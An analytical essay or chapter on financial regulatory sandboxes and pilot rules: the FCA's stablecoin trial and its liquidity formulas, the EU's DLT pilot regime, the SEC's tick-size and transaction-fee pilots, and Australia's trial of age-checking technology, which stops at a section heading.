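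Most firms found the process demanding, and some complained that officials would not compromise on the rules. Fahy found no sign that the risk checks were more superficial than in the FCA's ordinary procedures. Firms also described staff outside the innovation team, especially in enforcement, as much more suspicious of new technology. Allen might see this as a sensible safeguard, since the officials who helped a firm were separate from those who might later punish it. The complaint about paper documents suggests that established companies had more influence on the FCA than the start-ups in its sandbox.

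The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had better data in the case of Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning and information such as education and job history to decide who could borrow. Such a model might discriminate against groups that fair-lending law protects. The bureau gave Upstart a no-action letter, a tool the FCA also has, and in return received regular results from the model. The tests included running the same loan application through both a traditional model and Upstart's. In August 2019 the bureau reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers than the traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower.

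Few sandboxes provide a real comparison like this one. The World Bank concluded in 2020 that the tests had eased the bureau's concern about bias. But a lender can approve more people at lower rates overall and still treat one group unfairly, so the two headline figures don't settle the question of bias that prompted the tests. Upstart also supplied simulations to the bureau. An outsider would need the results for each group, and preferably a check by someone independent of the company, to know whether the officials had good reason to be reassured.

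Brazil's central bank recorded more of its reasoning. It opened its first sandbox cycle in December 2021 and admitted seven of 52 proposals. Some participants were large, established firms, including JP Morgan and Itaucard, the credit card business of one of Brazil's four largest banks. Two others wanted to trade a type of loan certificate on a blockchain without recording each sale with a registry authorised by the central bank. Their trials were directly relevant to the registration requirement because they could show whether the technology did the registry's job.

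Notes from 28 meetings of the committee in charge are public. Members debated whether firms needed any exemption, and rejected some projects that would have required a change in legislation. They worried that customers would mistake admission for official approval, and that participants would gain an unfair advantage over competitors. Participants had to tell customers that their product was experimental.

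Critics of the Brazilian scheme argue that it favoured large companies, which can afford the lawyers and paperwork that an application requires, and that it left too much initiative to the market. The list of participants partly supports this but does not show capture, and the committee's notes show that officials at least saw the danger.

### Telling capture from learning

A regulator may make the same decision whether it has learned from firms or been captured by them. For example, a rule might make lenders wait 24 hours before paying out a loan. Ten lenders try doing without the delay, report that customers are happier, and persuade the regulator to abolish the rule. The regulator may have learned that the rule was useless, or it may have adopted the lenders' view of it.

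The most informative evidence would be what happened to the borrowers. If similar customers defaulted no more often without the delay than with it, the regulator had a good reason to change the rule. If nobody measured defaults, it relied on the lenders' word. Before the trial, officials could also write down what result would make them keep the rule, so that they could not change the standard later. Consumer groups or university researchers could analyse the same data to see whether they reach the same conclusion.

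Patterns over several years would also help distinguish learning from capture. A regulator that is learning should sometimes find that a product is riskier than it expected and tighten a rule. If every change after a sandbox loosens the rules in the way participants asked, capture becomes more plausible, although the agency may have started with rules that were too strict. If the regulator penalises former participants less often than similar firms that never joined, for the same level of customer complaints, it is probably being lenient. Comparing penalties alone would mislead, because the sandbox may have chosen more careful firms or taught them to comply.

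No study of financial sandboxes appears to have made these comparisons. Sarro comes closest, because he followed how regulators acted after the trials, but he did not compare this with how they treated similar firms outside the sandbox. Fahy says her results can neither confirm nor rule out riskwashing. The studies of firms' funding did not examine how regulators behaved.

The evidence so far supports Allen's view that sandboxes create conditions that favor capture, but it does not show how often capture happens. Brazil's meeting notes would allow a modest first attempt to measure this. A researcher could list the exemptions participants asked for, check which ones the central bank later extended to the whole industry, and look for any evidence for each decision that came from sources other than the participants.

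## The UK stablecoin trial: draft rules tried out by four firms

A stablecoin is a digital token, recorded on a blockchain, whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, such as one pound. The issuer puts the money it receives into bank deposits, government debt and similar assets, and uses these assets to pay holders who return their coins.

The main danger is a run. If holders start to doubt that the pool of backing assets covers every coin, the first to redeem get their full pound, but the last may not. An issuer can also fail in a run if its assets are worth enough but take too long to sell. When the FCA drafted rules against these risks, it knew of no issuer in the UK that they would cover, so it had four firms try out the draft before it settled the final text. The FCA called this a world first.

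### From the draft to the final rules

The consultation ran from 28 May to 31 July 2025, according to the FCA's *Stablecoin issuance and cryptoasset custody* (2025). Under the draft, the pool of backing assets had to match the total value of all coins in existence. By default, an issuer could hold only "core" assets, meaning bank deposits that it could withdraw on demand and government debt due within a year. The deposits had to make up at least 5% of the pool. The issuer had to hold the pool on a statutory trust, which protects it from the issuer's creditors if the issuer fails, and use a custodian outside its corporate group. Any holder could redeem any amount, and the issuer had to order the payment by the end of the next business day.

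The Payments Association (2025), a trade body, called the regime "overly complex" and warned that, combined with the FCA's draft capital rules, it might leave the UK with no issuers, although its banking members broadly supported the proposals. GDF (2025), an industry body for digital assets, expected disproportionately high barriers to entry.

The FCA opened a special sandbox cohort on 26 November 2025 and took applications until 18 January 2026. It advertised a chance to influence policy as one of the benefits. Twenty firms applied, and in February the FCA chose four: Revolut (the finance app), Monee Financial Technologies, ReStabilise and VVTX. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, their proposals covered payments, settlement between financial institutions and crypto trading, and all four intended to issue coins under the new regime. They could test with real customers or with their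 own data, within their existing permissions. Testing was due to begin by the end of March.

The FCA's board made the final rules on 25 June 2026, and the regulator published them on 30 June in policy statement PS26/10, *Stablecoin issuance* (2026). They take effect on 25 October 2027. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the framework as largely unchanged in *Final rules for new UK crypto regime*.

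The board approved the rules less than five months after the FCA chose the firms, so the tests were either shorter than the sandbox's usual six months or unfinished when the FCA made its decisions.

### A formula without forecasts

The clearest change linked to the trial affects issuers that want to hold more than core assets. The rules also allow "expanded" assets, which include government debt with more than a year to run, some money market funds and short loans secured on government debt. An issuer may be tempted to hold too many of these for the sake of higher returns. The draft therefore set a minimum share of core assets for each coin, which the issuer had to recalculate every 14 redemption days (days on which it pays out redemptions). The calculation had four steps:

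1. Forecast redemptions for each of the next 14 redemption days and take the highest figure.
2. Look back over the past 180 redemption days and find the largest amount by which actual redemptions exceeded that day's forecast.
3. Count the days on which actual redemptions were at least 10% above the forecast. The more such days, the higher the multiplier applied to the largest shortfall.
4. Add the results and divide by the value of the pool.

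In short:

minimum core share = (highest forecast + largest shortfall × multiplier) ÷ pool

The idea was that an issuer should be able to cover its busiest expected day, plus a margin that grew if its forecasts had been poor.

The FCA received 41 written responses on this approach, with 52% in favour and 31% against. Critics found the calculation complex and a heavy burden to run. The sandbox firms added that forecasting might weigh more on smaller issuers, and the FCA also noted that new ones had too little data to forecast well. The final rule drops the forecasts:

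minimum core share = 5% in on-demand deposits + the higher of 5% and the largest daily redemption in the past 180 redemption days, as a percentage of that day's pool

The table illustrates both formulas with an invented pool of £100m. The first row uses the inputs from the FCA's worked example of the draft rules: a highest forecast of £2m, a largest shortfall of £8m (£10m redeemed against a forecast of £2m) and 45 days of significant error, which gives a multiplier of 1.75. It also assumes the £10m day was the busiest and the pool was worth £100m at the time.

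| Issuer with a £100m pool | Minimum core assets, draft | Minimum core assets, final |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest day £10m, poor forecasts | £16m | £15m |
| Busiest day £10m, never underestimated, £2m forecast for the next 14 days | £5m | £15m |
| Busiest day £1m, never underestimated, £1m forecast for the next 14 days | £5m | £10m |
| New issuer on its first day | £100m | £10m |

The draft figure in the first row is £2m plus 1.75 × £8m. The final figure is £5m in deposits plus £10m for the busiest day.

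In the second row, the largest shortfall is zero, so the draft formula gives only £2m, which the separate deposit requirement raises to £5m. Under the final rule, the same issuer needs three times as much, because accurate forecasting no longer lowers its minimum. The third row shows another reason for the increase. The draft let the same deposits count towards both the 5% deposit requirement and the core minimum, but the final rule doesn't. An issuer that uses expanded assets must therefore keep at least 10% of its pool in core assets, compared with 5% under the draft.

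New issuers gain most from the final rules. The draft had a strict workaround for their lack of history. For their first 90 redemption days (about four months for an issuer that redeems only on business days), they could hold only core assets. After that, their minimum share of core assets started at 85% and fell every 14 redemption days, unless an adapted version of the formula gave a higher figure. Under the final rules, a new issuer can hold up to 90% in expanded assets from the start if it notifies the FCA and its own liquidity planning supports this.

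The final rule also counts redemptions only from the date it begins to apply to a coin, so every issuer, including the four in the trial, will start without a record. Holders' behaviour is hardest to predict when a coin is new. The FCA made the calculation more frequent, on every redemption day, to make up for the missing forecasts, but this helps only once there have been redemptions to count.

The new rule makes it easier for a regulator to verify compliance. An official can recalculate the minimum from an issuer's redemption records, without having to judge whether thousands of forecasts were reasonable. The FCA's explanation, however, focuses on the burden for firms.

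It is less clear whether the rule serves its purpose under stress. The issuer in the first row has £15m in core assets and £85m in expanded ones. If holders redeem £20m in one day, it uses up its core assets and sells £5m of expanded assets. Its pool is now £80m, and its new minimum is 25% of that (5% plus the 20% it has just paid out), or £20m. Unless it can add its own money, it must sell another £20m of expanded assets at once, probably at bad prices, although one aim of the rule is to avoid forced sales. The draft would also have raised the minimum after such a day, but only at the next calculation, up to 14 redemption days later.

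A trial with a few customers is unlikely to include a run. The FCA could still study one by applying both formulas to the redemption records of large foreign stablecoins, many of which are visible on public blockchains. The policy statement does not report such a comparison.

### When the redemption clock starts

The FCA also partly credits the trial for a change to the redemption deadline. Before paying, an issuer has to check the holder's identity and look for signs of money laundering. This can take a while if the holder bought the coin from someone else and is new to the issuer. Under the draft, once the issuer had a valid request and all the information it needed for the checks, it had until the end of the next business day to complete them and order the payment.

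Under the final rules, the next-day deadline starts when the coin arrives in the issuer's wallet, and the FCA expects issuers to finish their checks before they accept it. Both the draft and the final rules count as next-day redemption, but the final rules set no time limit on ordinary checks. Under the draft, a holder who asked to redeem on Monday and sent every document the same day would have been paid by Tuesday evening, unless paying would have broken the law. Under the final rules, if the checks take until Thursday, the holder sends the coin that day and the issuer must order the payment by Friday.

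The FCA has told issuers not to create unreasonable barriers, and its general duty to treat retail customers well also applies, but both are much harder to enforce than a deadline. The policy statement does not give the trial's most useful potential result, which is how long checks took for new and existing customers, for small and large sums, and for holders abroad. If 95% of checks took an hour, the FCA could have kept the original deadline with an exception for difficult cases, but if most took three days, the draft was unworkable.

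The FCA had heard about this problem in two rounds of written comments before the four firms raised or confirmed it. Some respondents to its 2023 discussion paper said issuers might struggle to finish the identity checks in a day. The draft rules were meant to address this by starting the time limit only once the issuer had the customer's information. In the 2025 consultation, 48% of the 52 responses on redemption opposed the proposals and 38% supported them, and identity checks were again among the main complaints.

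### More flexible disclosures

The third change that the FCA links to the trial concerns what issuers must publish. The FCA says the firms showed a need for more flexibility, but it describes most of the change as a clarification of the draft. Issuers must update the figures on their pool and the number of coins at least every three months, in a format they choose. They report the pool by type of asset rather than listing each holding, and they need to name only those firms that hold more than 20% of it. The FCA justifies the 20% threshold as proportionate but does not say whether the idea came from the trial.

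This part of the policy statement contains the only concrete observation from the tests. Some respondents had complained that the documents would repeat each other. The FCA says it saw in the sandbox that the disclosure document could mention the holder's right to redeem, describe the steps and link to the issuer's terms and conditions. It concluded that the contract and the disclosure document overlap somewhat but serve different purposes, and kept both. Drafting the documents can reveal small points like this.

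### What the FCA kept, and what it changed for other reasons

The FCA rejected several objections. Although opponents outnumbered supporters, it kept next-day redemption for any amount because it thinks a universal right to redeem will increase trust in the coins. The Bank of England's rules for stablecoins big enough to affect the whole financial system are stricter and require same-day redemption.

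The FCA also kept the statutory trust, which 52% of respondents supported and 31% opposed. Opponents pointed out that some countries don't recognise trusts and that custodians there might refuse to hold assets on these terms. Some suggested using contracts instead, or having a separate company hold the pool. The FCA answered that a contract would not protect the assets from the issuer's creditors, and that a separate company could have creditors of its own. But it widened the rules on who can act as a custodian.

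The sandbox could hardly have tested the trust, because the rules that create it were not in force and the four firms were operating under their existing permissions. A trust also matters most when an issuer fails, and the FCA still has to consult on what happens to the pool in that case. The final rules leave those terms blank.

Three other changes followed written comments, and the FCA does not mention the trial in explaining them:

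- Issuers can now keep up to 20% of the pool with custodians in their own corporate group, and more if they can show that the limit would be disproportionate. The draft banned this entirely, and 60% of responses opposed the ban, the highest share against any of the proposals.
- Issuers can leave a surplus of up to 5% in the pool. The draft made them remove any surplus within a business day, even if it came from an ordinary rise in the price of government debt.
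- Issuers no longer need a separate account for money they have received but not yet allocated to the pool. Respondents could see no clear purpose for it.

People commenting on the draft rules seem to have found these issues without a live test, even though they are practical matters that such a test should be good at finding, such as how often a firm has to move money between accounts. The four firms may have raised the same points, since the FCA says that the cohort informed its approach in general. But on the published evidence, more of these issues came from consultation than from the trial.

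### How much the trial added

The FCA wanted to find out how practical its policy was, and it let firms try the draft rules while the wording could still change. The trial was closer to a feasibility test than almost anything in the sandbox's first ten years, but it is weak evidence for the particular changes that followed.

All four firms planned to issue coins, so they all stood to gain from lighter rules. Firms that had already decided the UK rules were unworkable had little reason to apply, and so did anyone who might want stricter rules, such as a consumer group. The FCA has not explained how the 16 rejected applicants differed from the four it chose. This selection effect matters more for claims about burden, which depend on which firms are asked, than for faults that any issuer would run into, such as a formula that needs data a new firm can't have.

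As far as the policy statement shows, no firm compared the draft formula with a simpler one or tried two versions of the redemption clock. The FCA settled on the final formula after the consultation and has not said whether the firms tried it, so they may have tested only the draft that it replaced.

The statement doesn't give the number of coins the firms issued, how many people redeemed them or whether any tests involved real customers. On the forecasting rule, it includes the firms' views on what might happen to smaller issuers but no results from forecasts the firms made. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the firms discovered these problems by trying to comply or already held these opinions when they applied. This also makes it hard to assess the risk of regulatory capture, which sandboxes generally carry. The formula became much easier for newcomers like the four firms and harder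 for issuers with accurate forecasts, which could reflect either lobbying or a sensible response to a lack of data.

The trial was also a missed opportunity to gather evidence on costs. Several respondents told the FCA that it had underestimated the cost of systems and staff, but they gave no figures. The FCA raised its estimate for legal and familiarisation work from £11,000 to £50,000 per firm and updated the cost of capital requirements. It kept its other estimates, including about £100,000 per firm to set up next-day redemption and £14,000 a year to run it, because the feedback did not show how they were wrong. Four companies were preparing to issue stablecoins under FCA supervision at the time, and their invoices and staff hours would have been better evidence than the FCA or the respondents had.

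Much of what the trial showed was already in the written responses. The British Blockchain Association (2025) had called the draft's approach to the pool robust but in need of refinement, and asked for proportionate requirements for smaller issuers. The FCA describes the sandbox firms' views on forecasting as similar to those in the consultation.

The trial may still have influenced the decision. A majority of written responses supported the forecasting approach, so the FCA could easily have kept it. Firms working with the draft made the same complaint as the critics, which may have persuaded officials, though the critics' arguments alone may have been enough.

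The call for firms produced one new piece of evidence before any test began. The FCA had assumed that ten issuers would enter the UK market over ten years. It raised that figure to 25, partly because 20 firms applied to the cohort and partly because it had made the rules easier to work with. The applications weaken The Payments Association's warning that nobody would launch a coin, but they do not disprove it, because applying for a sandbox place is much cheaper than launching.

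The FCA can still publish more. The regime does not start until October 2027, and the FCA has said it will monitor how the formula works and may change it. A short anonymised report on how long identity checks took, how far off the firms' forecasts were and what compliance cost would help future issuers plan. It would also let outsiders judge whether the FCA changed the right rules.

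## Pilot rules in securities markets: one optional, one compulsory

The four firms in the stablecoin trial volunteered, and the FCA had no comparison group of similar firms following a different rule. Two larger trials in securities markets show what changes when a government can compel firms to take part. The EU offered temporary, lighter rules to any qualifying firm that applied, while US regulators imposed a new rule on some shares, chosen at random, but not on others.

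### The EU's lighter rules for blockchain trading

When an investor buys a share in the EU, a broker normally passes on the order and a trading venue matches it with a seller. A central securities depository, which keeps the official record of ownership, then exchanges the share for cash, usually two business days later. On a distributed ledger such as a blockchain, one operator could do all of this in seconds by swapping a digital token that represents the share for digital money. But much of EU law assumes separate institutions do these jobs, so the operator would break several rules even if its system were safe.

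The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/858* (2022) created a pilot regime for trading and settlement systems that use distributed ledger technology, which has applied since 23 March 2023. An operator asks its national regulator to exempt it from particular duties and proposes other safeguards in their place. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, gives a non-binding opinion on the exemptions.

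ESMA's *Authorised DLT Market Infrastructures* (2026) lists the exemptions for the six operators that had permission by January 2026. The last column here gives the number of articles and legal definitions that the regulator waived.

| Operator | Country | Permission from | Activity | Provisions waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSD Prague | Czech Republic | October 2024 | Settlement | 6 |
| 21X | Germany | December 2024 | Trading and settlement | 19 |
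| 360X | Germany | April 2025 | Trading | 0 |
| Axiology | Lithuania | July 2025 | Trading and settlement | 14 |
| Lise | France | October 2025 | Trading and settlement | 20 |
| Securitize | Spain | November 2025 | Trading and settlement | 19 |

Boerse Stuttgart's platform Seturion received a licence in October 2026, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Boerse Stuttgart Group erhält DLT-TSS-Lizenz* (2026). That brings the total number of licences to at least seven.

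The five operators that took exemptions have six in common. These exempt them from duties to prevent late settlement, deal with it when it happens, use standard message formats, keep clients' assets in separate accounts, guarantee that a completed settlement is legally final, and settle in central bank money. 21X, Lise and Securitize may also let members of the public trade without a broker. In return, 21X offered to test investors' knowledge, have outsiders check its code before use and talk to the German regulator every month.

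The regime also limits size. The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), a discussion paper for member states, gives the current limits. Shares qualify only if the company is worth less than €500m, bonds only if the issue is below €1bn, and investment funds only if they manage less than €500m. An operator cannot admit new securities if they would take its total above €6bn, and at €9bn it has to start leaving the regime. Permissions lapse after six years.

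Under the review clause, ESMA had to assess the regime by 24 March 2026 and advise the Commission on whether to extend it, change it or make it permanent. The Commission then had three months to present its own report.

### Why few operators joined

According to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Publishes Outcome Of First Year Of The DLT Pilot Regime* (2024), no regulator had authorised an operator by April 2024, so ESMA had nothing to assess after the first year. It sent the EU institutions a letter instead of the report the regulation required.

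ESMA (2025) published its full review in June 2025, nine months early, when there were three operators. By the end of May, CSD Prague had recorded six share issues worth €11.9m in total and one bond issue worth €401. 21X had recorded one debt issue worth up to $500m, and 360X had not started.

ESMA gives several reasons for the low uptake. Firms found the size limits too restrictive, because they exclude many large companies and well-established securities. Set-up costs were high, especially for newcomers to EU financial regulation. Firms were also unsure how long the regime would last, and an operator that outgrew the limits would have to wind down. The platforms had no live connection to established depositories. They also could not settle in central bank money, so they relied on substitutes such as e-money tokens, which expose investors to the risk that the issuer fails.

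360X shows how one remaining duty can block a project. The company wanted to run a trading venue for tokenised securities, but the law still required a central securities depository to record anything traded there. 360X could find no ledger-based settlement service that met this requirement, so it put its application on hold. It resumed in December 2024 after finding a suitable system at Clearstream, an established depository. The venue now uses no distributed ledger for trading and needs no exemptions, so although it counts as a participant in the pilot, it tests none of the lighter rules.

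### What low uptake shows

The low uptake reflects the terms on offer. Firms could legally run these platforms, but few thought it worth the cost, so the regime produced little of the experience that lawmakers wanted. The UK's sandbox, which required a much smaller commitment, accepted 166 firms in its first five years.

Which term put firms off is less clear. The €6bn ceiling had not yet stopped any firm from growing, since even 21X's issue, at its maximum, would have used less than a tenth of it. The ceiling could still have deterred firms with larger plans, and several potential applicants told regulators that the fixed limits were their main reason for not applying. But firms that want higher limits have an incentive to say this, and weak demand for tokenised securities would also have kept the number of operators low. Part of the shortfall was due to delay. In June 2025 ESMA listed applications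 from Axiology, Lise and Securitize as under review, and all three firms had permission by the end of November.

The number of operators is almost no guide to whether these duties can be lifted safely. ESMA considered the risk to the financial system low, but mainly because the platforms were small and unconnected to the rest of the market. It also acknowledged that it lacked the evidence to assess the regime's risks and effectiveness. The exemptions are more useful to lawmakers, because five operators using different technology in five countries all needed relief from the same six duties. This is a good sign that these duties clash with distributed ledgers in general. Firms may ask for more relief than they need, although having to propose a substitute safeguard for each duty discourages this.

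### The plan to widen the regime

On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed a much larger regime as part of a capital markets package, which the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the further development of capital market integration* (2025) summarises. The proposal would admit all types of financial instrument, raise the €6bn ceiling to €100bn and the €9bn exit point to €150bn, and stop permissions lapsing after six years. Smaller settlement platforms could choose a simplified version with lower ceilings. By 2030 the Commission would have to decide whether to move the regime into permanent law.

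Operators could also ask for exemptions beyond the fixed list if they showed that a duty was incompatible with the technology, or highly disproportionate, and offered a safeguard that achieved the same aim. This resembles the "technically feasible" clauses in some laws, except that the operator has to make its case to the regulator before it departs from the rule. Several member states worried that regulators would have too much discretion and that firms would look for the most lenient country.

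Governments also disagreed about the time limit. Some thought an indefinite "pilot" would discourage investment, while others wanted to keep the regime experimental. The existing operators wanted fast legislation above all. In *Call for Action from DLT operators and applicants* (2026), Jurgilas, Heinzle and colleagues, who run or plan to run such platforms, warned that the regime could become a "success trap" if legislation came too late. In member states' comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Hungary sympathised with fast-tracking this part of the package.

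The proposal cannot become law until the Council and Parliament both approve the final text. Member states agreed their position on the whole package on 9 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026). In Parliament, the lead lawmaker, Markus Ferber, drafted a compromise that would broaden access and give ESMA a stronger role in decisions on exemptions (Roux, *EU lawmakers consider broader access to DLT regime with stronger ESMA role*, 2026).

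If uptake rises after the reform, it will be hard to tell why, because the reform would change the size limits, the eligible securities and the time limit together. PostTrade 360's *ECB names first Pontes DLT operators* reports that the European Central Bank also planned to launch a link in September 2026 that lets ledger platforms settle in central bank money. Lawmakers could have learned which obstacle mattered most by removing them one at a time, but operators would have had to wait longer.

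### Wider price steps for randomly chosen shares

US rules normally require investors to quote share prices in steps, or ticks, of at least one cent. Some critics argued that such small steps made dealing in small companies' shares unprofitable, so few firms were willing to do it. In June 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ordered the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, to design a trial of wider steps. NYSE's *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) describes how the plan came about.

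The SEC approved the plan in May 2015. In *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving the National Market System Plan to Implement* (2015), it said wider ticks could make small companies' shares easier to trade and help the companies raise money, but could also raise investors' costs. It chose a test because it did not know which effect would be larger.

The trial began on 3 October 2016 and ran for two years. According to FINRA's *Tick Size Pilot Program*, there were three test groups of about 400 securities each, plus a control group, which had about 1,200. The control group kept the one-cent tick, and the test groups had progressively stricter rules:

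- In Group 1, investors had to quote prices in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between.
- In Group 2, trades as well as quotes had to be in five-cent steps, with some exceptions.
- Group 3 had the same rules as Group 2, plus a "trade-at" rule that generally stopped a venue from matching the best public price unless it was already displaying that price.

Five-cent price steps could affect small and large investors differently. Suppose 500 shares are on sale at $10.01 and another 500 at each cent above that. Someone buying 100 shares pays $10.01 each, while a fund buying 5,000 has to buy at every price up to $10.10 and pays $10.055 on average. With five-cent steps, the lowest selling price might be $10.05, so the small buyer pays four cents more per share. If the extra profit attracts enough sellers to offer 5,000 shares at $10.05, the fund pays half a cent less per share,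 but otherwise it may pay more too.

The exchanges compared how each group had changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens August 2018* (2018), by a trading firm with an interest in the outcome, explains that they used April to September 2016 as the period before the pilot and October 2016 to December 2017 as the period during it. In short:

effect = (test group during − test group before) − (control group during − control group before)

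Subtracting the control group's change removes the effects of factors that influenced the whole market. In early data published by NYSE, average daily trading volume was generally higher for all stocks, including the control group. Without that group, supporters of wider ticks could have attributed the whole increase to wider ticks.

Economists who compared the groups found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened and more shares were on offer at those prices. The average size of trades rose only slightly, which NYSE took as a sign that large institutions had not changed how they traded. Trading became more scattered across venues in Groups 1 and 2 and less so in Group 3, as expected from the trade-at rule.

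The SEC let the pilot expire at the end of September 2018 and did not make the wider ticks permanent. In 2024 it approved a smaller tick, of half a cent, for shares that already trade at very narrow spreads.

The evidence is strong for effects that appear quickly, such as the cost of trading. It is much weaker on whether wider ticks help small companies raise money, because a bank has little reason to hire analysts or dealers for a rule that may end in two years. Traders could also move money from test shares to control shares, which would change both groups and distort the comparison.

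The pilot also imposed costs on people who never agreed to take part. Anyone placing a small order in an affected share was likely to pay more for two years. Exchanges and brokers had to adapt their systems to four sets of rules and collect the data. Almost 17 months passed between approval and the start of trading under the pilot.

### The court ruling on the Transaction Fee Pilot

The SEC adopted a second randomised trial on 19 December 2018. US exchanges often charge one side of a trade a fee and pay the other side a rebate. Critics suspect that brokers send customers' orders wherever the rebate is highest instead of where the customer gets the best deal. The trial was meant to gather data on this potential harm, according to the Courthouse News report on the case.

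The SEC planned to assign 1,460 randomly selected stocks to two test groups and use others as controls. It would have lowered the maximum fee to $0.0010 per share, a third of the usual cap, in one group and banned rebates in the other. The NYSE, Nasdaq and Cboe exchange groups sued in February 2019, and a federal appeals court struck the pilot down on 16 June 2020.

The judges objected mainly to the pilot's purpose. The D.C. Circuit (2020) wrote that the pilot was a way to collect data that might later show whether the SEC needed to act, and "was not a trial run of a new regulation." Goodwin's *Big Win for Stock Exchanges as DC Circuit Court Grounds SEC Transaction* (2020) says that the SEC had identified no problem with the existing rules and proposed no remedy. According to Thomson Reuters' *Appeals Court Tosses SEC's Maker-Taker Pilot*, Judge Harry Edwards found nothing in the SEC's rulemaking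 powers that allowed a "one-off" regulation merely to obtain information. The court also gave weight to the pilot's cost and to the fact that it burdened exchanges but not the private trading venues that compete with them.

The ruling did not forbid experiments with rules. Sherry (2020) reports that one judge agreed with the result but wrote separately that the SEC can run experimental pilots even without specific permission from Congress. The judge thought the SEC had to say more clearly what the problem was and how the rule would help. A US agency that wants to randomise is therefore on safer ground if it first identifies a harm, proposes a rule to reduce it and then tests that rule. A feasibility test fits this condition fairly well because it starts with a draft requirement.

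The ruling creates a problem for an agency that is undecided. The SEC wanted evidence before taking sides in a fundamental disagreement about rebates. An experiment is most useful in that situation, but the SEC's openness weakened its legal position. Congress could remove the problem by authorising a trial in a statute. The EU's pilot regime had such backing from the start because the legislature created it, and firms had little reason to sue because it was optional.

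### When random assignment can test a rule

Optional and compulsory pilots are good at answering different questions. Volunteers who try to build a real system can show which duties it cannot meet, as the EU operators did. Measuring a duty's effect on a market requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and the EU regime had no comparison group. The few firms that applied may also have been unusually committed to the technology, a selection effect that random assignment avoids.

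Random assignment needs large numbers to work. If an outcome typically varies by σ from one share to another, the typical difference between two random groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ shares, through chance alone, is

σ × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With 400 test shares and 1,200 control shares, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is about 0.06σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, so even a modest effect is detectable. If the FCA had split its four stablecoin firms into two pairs, the standard error would have been 1σ, and only a very large effect would have been detectable.

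The Tick Size Pilot had a large sample because the SEC randomised stocks instead of trading firms. The same broker could handle stocks in every group, so differences between brokers mattered much less. Regulators that supervise only a few firms can sometimes randomise products, customers or transactions instead. This doesn't work for a duty that applies to the whole company, such as holding enough capital or planning for its failure, because the company cannot meet that duty for some stocks and not others.

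## Australia's trial of age-checking technology

Australia's minimum age for social media applied to every child in the country on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The government still tested the technology that platforms would need to check ages, after passing the law but before it took effect.

Australian law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parliament enacted the law in November 2024, according to AVN, a trade publication for the adult entertainment industry. The government awarded the contract for the Age Assurance Technology Trial that month, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS wins contract to run Australia’s age assurance trial*. The organisers planned to finish by the end of June 2025, but the government published the final report on 31 August, according to Dundas Lawyers'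 *Federal Government releases report into age verification trials*. *Early days* (2026), an evaluation by the online-safety regulator eSafety, confirms that the requirement took effect on 10 December 2025.

The results arrived about 14 weeks before the start date. eSafety could use them in its guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, but they came too late to influence the age limit or the wording of the duty.

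### What the organisers tested

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body that certifies age-check products, led the trial, and the software consultancy KJR ran the tests. The government had set aside A$6.5 million, according to the Australian Department of Social Services. More than 60 products from 48 suppliers took part, and most used one of three methods:

- **Age verification** finds a person's date of birth in a document or database and checks that the record belongs to that person.
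- **Age estimation** uses AI to guess a person's age, usually from a selfie. One supplier's software analysed hand movements instead.
- **Age inference** works from other facts about a person or their behaviour. Someone who has held the same email account for 20 years, for example, is almost certainly an adult.

A platform can combine these methods, for instance by asking for a document only when the face estimate is unclear.

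Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) describes tests on roughly 1,300 people at 11 schools in five states and territories. The organisers also used mystery shoppers, who tried the products as ordinary customers would. Document checks were 97% accurate on average among the mystery shoppers. But the organisers acknowledged that exact checks on children are difficult because suppliers have little access to children's records. Estimates of age from faces therefore matter most for an age limit of 16.

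### What the errors mean for a 16-year-old

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The best systems in the trial had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025). Across six suppliers, the average error for 16-year-olds was 2.7 years.

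Suppose a system has an average error of one year and guesses too high as often as too low. For someone who turned 16 today, a little over half of its guesses will fall between 15 and 17. Half of all its guesses will be below 16, so it will wrongly refuse that person half the time. If the average error is 2.7 years, a little over half of its guesses will fall between about 13 and 19.

The table shows the share of children that a system would estimate to be 16 or over. The two middle columns assume that the errors follow a bell curve with no bias and that each child is halfway between birthdays. The last column shows the trial's actual results, with an average error of about 2.8 years for these ages.

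| Child's age | Average error of 1 year | Average error of 2.8 years | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2% | 24% | 38% |
| 14 | 12% | 33% | 59% |
| 15 | 34% | 44% | 73% |
| 16 | 66% | 56% | 86% |

The trial's systems passed more children at every age than unbiased errors of the same size would explain, so they tended to overestimate age. This kept many 16-year-olds from being wrongly refused, but it also let through almost three-quarters of 15-year-olds and a quarter of children under 13.

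Even these figures probably overstate the systems' accuracy, because the organisers left out two suppliers that performed consistently badly at this age limit. The sample is also small at the age that matters most, with only 374 tests on 15-year-olds. Those tests probably involved far fewer faces, since students tried several systems. The report also gives two different rates for wrongful refusals of 16-year-olds, 13.9% in the table and 8.5% in the text.

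As a remedy, the organisers propose a buffer. A platform would let people in on the face check alone only if the software estimated their age at 19 or over, well above the limit, and would send borderline cases to a second check. The organisers' own data cast doubt on their claim that wrong passes "tend to zero" at estimates of 19 to 20. The results for 15-year-olds fit a bell curve centred on almost 18 with a standard deviation of about three years, which would still put about a third of 15-year-olds at 19 or over. About half of 16-year-olds would have to take the second check, and many of them have no official document to show. A platform that chose one of the best suppliers would do better than this average.

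### Skin tone and sex

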